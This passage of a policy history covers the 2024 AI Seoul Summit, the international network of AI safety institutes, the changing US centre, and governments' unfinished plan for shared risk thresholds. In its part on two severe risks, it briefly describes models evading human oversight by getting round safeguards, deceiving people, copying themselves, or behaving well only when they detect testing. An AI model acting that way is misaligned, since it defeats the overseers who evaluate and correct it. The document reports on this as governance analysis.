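The EU and the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US agreed to the Seoul Statement of Intent. Without a network of institutes, each country would test models in its own way, companies would face overlapping requests, and no institute could easily build on another's results. Hogarth hoped that a network would divide the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with governments.

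The leaders signed a weaker statement than the British press release suggested. The release said that they had agreed "to launch" a network and that this "will include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and pooling resources. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders express a "shared ambition to develop" a network and list steps that their cooperation "may include": sharing information about the capabilities, limitations and risks of models "as appropriate", monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating tests "where appropriate".

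They did not settle who could join, who would pay or whether there would be a permanent staff. They also did not decide how an institute could share a company's confidential information, or what the other institutes should do if one found a dangerous model. The Guardian pointed out at the time that the institutes still had to agree on how to work together, and had only until the French summit to show that they had mastered the testing they were supposed to coordinate.

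The institutes made a reasonable start. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya as a member but not Germany or Italy. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the two sets of results within weeks of each other. In July 2025 AISI reported on an international exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information.

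The American institute then became the network's weakest member. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but it continued to test models. In the summer of 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Zhipu had promised a safety framework in Seoul and never published one, so the public would not otherwise have had this information. In July CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

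Turmoil in its leadership and a loss of openness damaged CAISI. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety assessments. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it.

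By late October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget of $10 million a year is small, about an eighth of AISI's, though most of the leading developers are American. Some work connected with the centre is still being published, including a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale AI released in October, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*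 (2026).

The network has also changed its name. By February 2026 it was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which drops both "safety" and "institutes". This change does reflect a narrower focus. AISI's notices of the network's 2026 meetings, including one in Seoul that July, are about best practice and open questions in evaluation. This work is useful and the Seoul statement called for it, but the leaders had also talked of monitoring harms and incidents, which the notices do not mention.

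Britain has been adding agreements with individual countries. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April 2026 that the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). AISI signed a pact with its Australian counterpart in May, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement in June. These agreements give Britain partners if the American centre withdraws further, but they cannot replace it, because the US government has far more influence than any middle power over the companies that build most frontier models.

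### Systemic safety

Testing can show what a model can do, but the damage it does also depends on where people use it and how well prepared everyone else is. Hogarth made this point in the progress report, and it was the reasoning behind what Donelan called systemic safety. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse to make fake images, but somebody will use another model. The government's announcement suggested that researchers could instead look for ways to stop the images spreading on the platforms that carry them.

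In Seoul, Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research of this kind, on threats such as deepfakes and cyberattacks and on how to gain the benefits of AI, including higher productivity. Shahar Avin, a researcher on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led the programme at AISI with Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, and the Alan Turing Institute were partners. Applicants had to be based in the UK.

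According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, AISI expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and to invite larger bids later. AISI went ahead after the change of government, opening applications in October 2024 for grants of up to £200,000 each and announcing 20 recipients in April 2025. The first round therefore cost at most £4 million, less than half of what Donelan had announced.

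Bennett welcomed the grants as a good start and agreed with their reasoning, since safety "isn't something you can sufficiently test for in a lab". But she said they would have to lead to "a much more substantial programme" on social and systemic risks. For a while, the larger sums went to other work. The Alignment Project, which AISI runs with outside partners, had raised £27 million by February 2026 and was funding 60 projects. It funds research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, while systemic safety was meant to cover risks beyond that.

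In October 2026 the Treasury announced funding closer to what Bennett wanted, though not under Donelan's label. Alongside extra money for AISI, it announced £165 million to detect and counter biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These three sums total about 35 times the grants of 2024. They cover the hardest security threats, where AISI's tests had shown models improving quickly. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year for the effect of AI on jobs, a slower and more diffuse systemic risk.

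## The ministers' joint statement

After the AI Seoul Summit, the companies wrote their own thresholds, and AISI had no power to impose any. Governments could still have set thresholds together, and ministers raised that possibility in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which they agreed on 22 May 2024. The statement has 19 numbered paragraphs, divided into a preamble, parts on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and a "way forward".

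The EU and the ten countries behind the Seoul Declaration signed the statement, along with 17 other countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Brazil, Ireland and China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign this statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined as new signatories.

The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, not the leaders' session, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The UK government did not explain why China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join the agreement.

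Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, made one of the session's more specific proposals. He asked ministers to agree on red lines, meaning risks that no country should tolerate. He also wanted a network of testers in every major centre of AI development to give early warning, and shared plans for responding when a model crossed a red line. The ministers' statement contains weaker versions of the red lines and the network, but nothing resembling the response plans.

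### Two severe risks

In paragraph 1.1, which opens the safety section, ministers call it "imperative" to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". In 1.2 they turn to frontier AI and "recognize" three roles for themselves: establishing frameworks for managing its risks, promoting credible outside evaluations, and helping to identify thresholds. The first role covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, so it excludes models that a company uses internally and never releases.

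Paragraph 1.2 also lists what governments might consider when they assess a model, including its capabilities and limitations, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people are likely to use or misuse it, and how many people it reaches.

Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 are the most specific in the statement, because each names a severe risk. The risk in 1.3 is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Ministers linked this to existing law, including the treaties that ban such weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep the weapons from terrorists and other private groups. They did not define "meaningfully", which anyone setting a threshold would have to quantify.

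The risk in 1.4 is that a model could evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers included a model's "propensity" to do these things, meaning what it tends to do, as well as its capability. Propensity is harder to test, since a model may behave well only when it can tell that it is being watched. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

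Neither paragraph mentions cyberattacks, although AISI was already testing for them and most of the damage that worried governments in 2026 was of this kind. But naming deception and self-replication by AI as severe risks was a real step forward for 27 governments in 2024, when many politicians still thought of them as science fiction.

### "Plan", "ambition" and "agree"

Ministers set out what they would do about these risks in paragraph W3. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The deadline applied only to developing proposals, so a discussion paper in January 2025 would have met it. Ministers did not appoint anyone to write the proposals, and they did not choose a meeting at which to adopt them.

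The UK government's press release announced this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not described the thresholds as shared, and they had planned to identify them but had not agreed to adopt any. Further down, the press release correctly describes an ambition to develop proposals, but the stronger version spread. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that governments had committed to "collectively agreeing on risk thresholds".

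The press release also says that countries "committed to working with companies" on safeguards against models that evade oversight. In paragraph 1.4 of the statement, ministers only "acknowledge the necessity" of preventing misuse and misalignment, including by working with companies on such safeguards. They used the word "committed" four times, all outside the part on safety: twice about giving small firms and researchers access to AI resources (2.3), once about AI education (3.2) and once about supporting advances in AI (3.3). Getting so many governments to name the risks at all probably required weak verbs, but Donelan's department should not have replaced them with stronger ones in its press release.

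Even if the ministers had made a firm promise, it would have covered less than the press release implies. They wanted to find the point at which a risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". A model past that point would need safeguards, but its developer could still release it. Only the companies had promised to halt, and they would set their own thresholds for doing so.

The ministers kept one promise from their joint statement in full. They had looked forward to the final version of Bengio's scientific report before the French summit, and it appeared in January 2025.

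### Safety, innovation and inclusivity

The rest of the statement is about the benefits of AI. Under innovation, ministers called for rules on personal data and copyright (2.1), wider use of AI in public services and industry (2.2), access to computing and other resources for small firms (2.3), and low-power chips and cleaner data centres (2.4). Under inclusivity, they wanted the benefits to reach vulnerable groups (3.1), better AI education and joint research with developing countries (3.2), and progress on problems such as climate change and global health (3.3).

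President Yoon had wanted this wider agenda, and it divided the participants. Jack Clark of Anthropic and Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, feared it would reduce attention to the gravest risks. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, and Janil Puthucheary, a minister from Singapore, thought regulation should target the uses of AI. Donelan replied that inclusivity should cover "all the potential risks". The word had a slightly different meaning in the ministers' text, whose three paragraphs on inclusivity are mostly about sharing benefits.

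Regulating how AI is used makes sense where there is somebody to regulate, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool or a bank that scores loans. It works less well for the two risks in 1.3 and 1.4. Someone building a biological weapon is already breaking the law, and a model might evade oversight inside the company training it, before anyone uses it.

The text only partly justified the fear of dilution, since it gives safety more paragraphs than innovation or inclusivity and the most precise language. CSIS nonetheless thought the criticism had "some merit", because the focus on safety had set Bletchley apart from the many other international meetings on AI. It also reported that French officials planned to make safety one of five topics at the next summit. Tegmark and Clark's criticism was more accurate for the summits that followed than for Seoul.

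The guest list also drew complaints. The Guardian reported that no Korean civil society groups were present and that only the largest AI businesses had been invited. Roeland Decorte, president of the AI Founders Association, warned that this risked a focus on "flashy large-scale models" that only a handful of companies could afford to build. Ten academic and civil society organisations did attend, including Beijing-based Concordia AI, which makes the reported absence of Korean groups odd for a summit on inclusivity held in Seoul.

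It is unclear how much additional guests could have changed the agreements. The Guardian's *What we learned from the global AI summit in South Korea* (2024) called them "toothless" and said officials had largely settled them before the delegates arrived. Its reporter still thought the summit was worthwhile, because a fixed date and a public event had given everyone a reason to sign.

### What happened to the thresholds

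Researchers took up the ministers' plan quickly. In June 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out that companies were mostly defining thresholds by what a model can do, and that nobody knew whether this kept the risk at an acceptable level. That summer the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, held a *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Its questions included how governments could set thresholds and what they should require of a system that exceeded one.

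The OECD also worked with outside researchers on a survey of experts, described in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 responded to at least some of the survey's 98 statements. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also agreed that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

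The experts disagreed about almost everything needed to specify a threshold, including how to justify it and how many levels there should be. They also disagreed about the role of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Compute is easy to measure, but developers can get around a limit on it, and most of the experts thought it should never be the only test of unacceptable risk. Schuett and colleagues caution that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may have implied that they were.

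By January 2025 several groups were pressing governments to follow through. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), The Future Society, a non-profit, called on the Paris summit to add concrete thresholds to the companies' voluntary ones. CFG, a European think tank, made its own suggestions in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*.

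Governments produced a two-hour panel session, which AISI and the OECD held on 7 February 2025 at a science conference linked to the summit. The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) contains the programme. Speakers from the nuclear and aviation fields described how their industries set thresholds. American aviation regulators, for instance, want the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

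The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the discussion. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a figure for AI, because the systems are new, keep changing and can do many different things. Others objected that nuclear power had also been new when regulators began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers finished with a list of open questions, including what should happen if a model crosses a threshold.

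### Paris and New Delhi

The main summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. In its final statement, the AI Action Summit (2025) commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement did not mention thresholds and was mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and the public interest.

China signed the statement, but Britain and the United States refused. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* complained that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to tell exactly what the British government disagreed with. The American objections were different. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and CSIS's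 *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity.

Britain's complaint would have been a good argument for the thresholds Donelan had announced nine months earlier, but the spokesperson did not mention them. By then both Britain and the United States had new governments, and no one in Seoul had been assigned to continue the plan.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Britain, the United States, China and the EU again all endorsed the declaration, as MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported. At first, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, and New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, later put the total at 91. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete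 commitments in the declaration.

| Text | UK | US | China | Thresholds set by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | None promised |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Plan to identify them |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Not mentioned |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | No concrete commitments |

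*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary promises that companies made in New Delhi. They would publish anonymised data on how people use AI, and test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both promises fit the innovation and inclusivity parts of the Seoul statement. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but these risks were missing from the official outcome. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI.

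India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised "dangerous capability thresholds" in his May 2024 foreword to the scientific report. He also wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

Governments still have no shared thresholds of the kind that ministers planned in Seoul. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that no authoritative and universally accepted set exists, and quotes the ministers' description of what they wanted. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) traces efforts to define intolerable AI risks back to Seoul, but the later capability thresholds it describes are companies' own. It also mentions the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign with supporters around the world.

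Some governments have legal thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. These figures determine which developers must follow the rules, but they do not define how much help with a weapon is too much. The EU's threshold did not come from the Seoul summit, since member states gave the Act their final approval on the summit's first day.

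### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails", all of which have forerunners in the Seoul statement.

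| Manchester Compact | Closest passage in the Seoul statement |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Models that evade human oversight (1.4) |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Accountability and transparency (1.1), without incident reports |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Credible external evaluations (1.2) |
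| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Chemical and biological weapons (1.3), global health (3.3) |

The fear of AI that builds better AI is new, and ministers did not mention it in 2024. This would happen inside the companies, possibly with unreleased models, and the ministers' promise of risk frameworks did not cover such work. Burnham's central principle, that humans must keep control, is also blunter than anything in the Seoul text. But it does not specify when a developer should stop, and none of the four guardrails includes a threshold.

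AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. These could include the missing numbers, but so far Burnham has promised only to put the standards up for discussion.

One advantage of the G20 over the Seoul group is that China belongs to it. Argentina, Brazil, Russia and South Africa, none of which signed in Seoul, are also members. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of these countries or the United States could hold up an agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both Washington and Beijing on board. The United States and China have both signed two of the four summit texts since 2023, neither of which contained a plan for thresholds.
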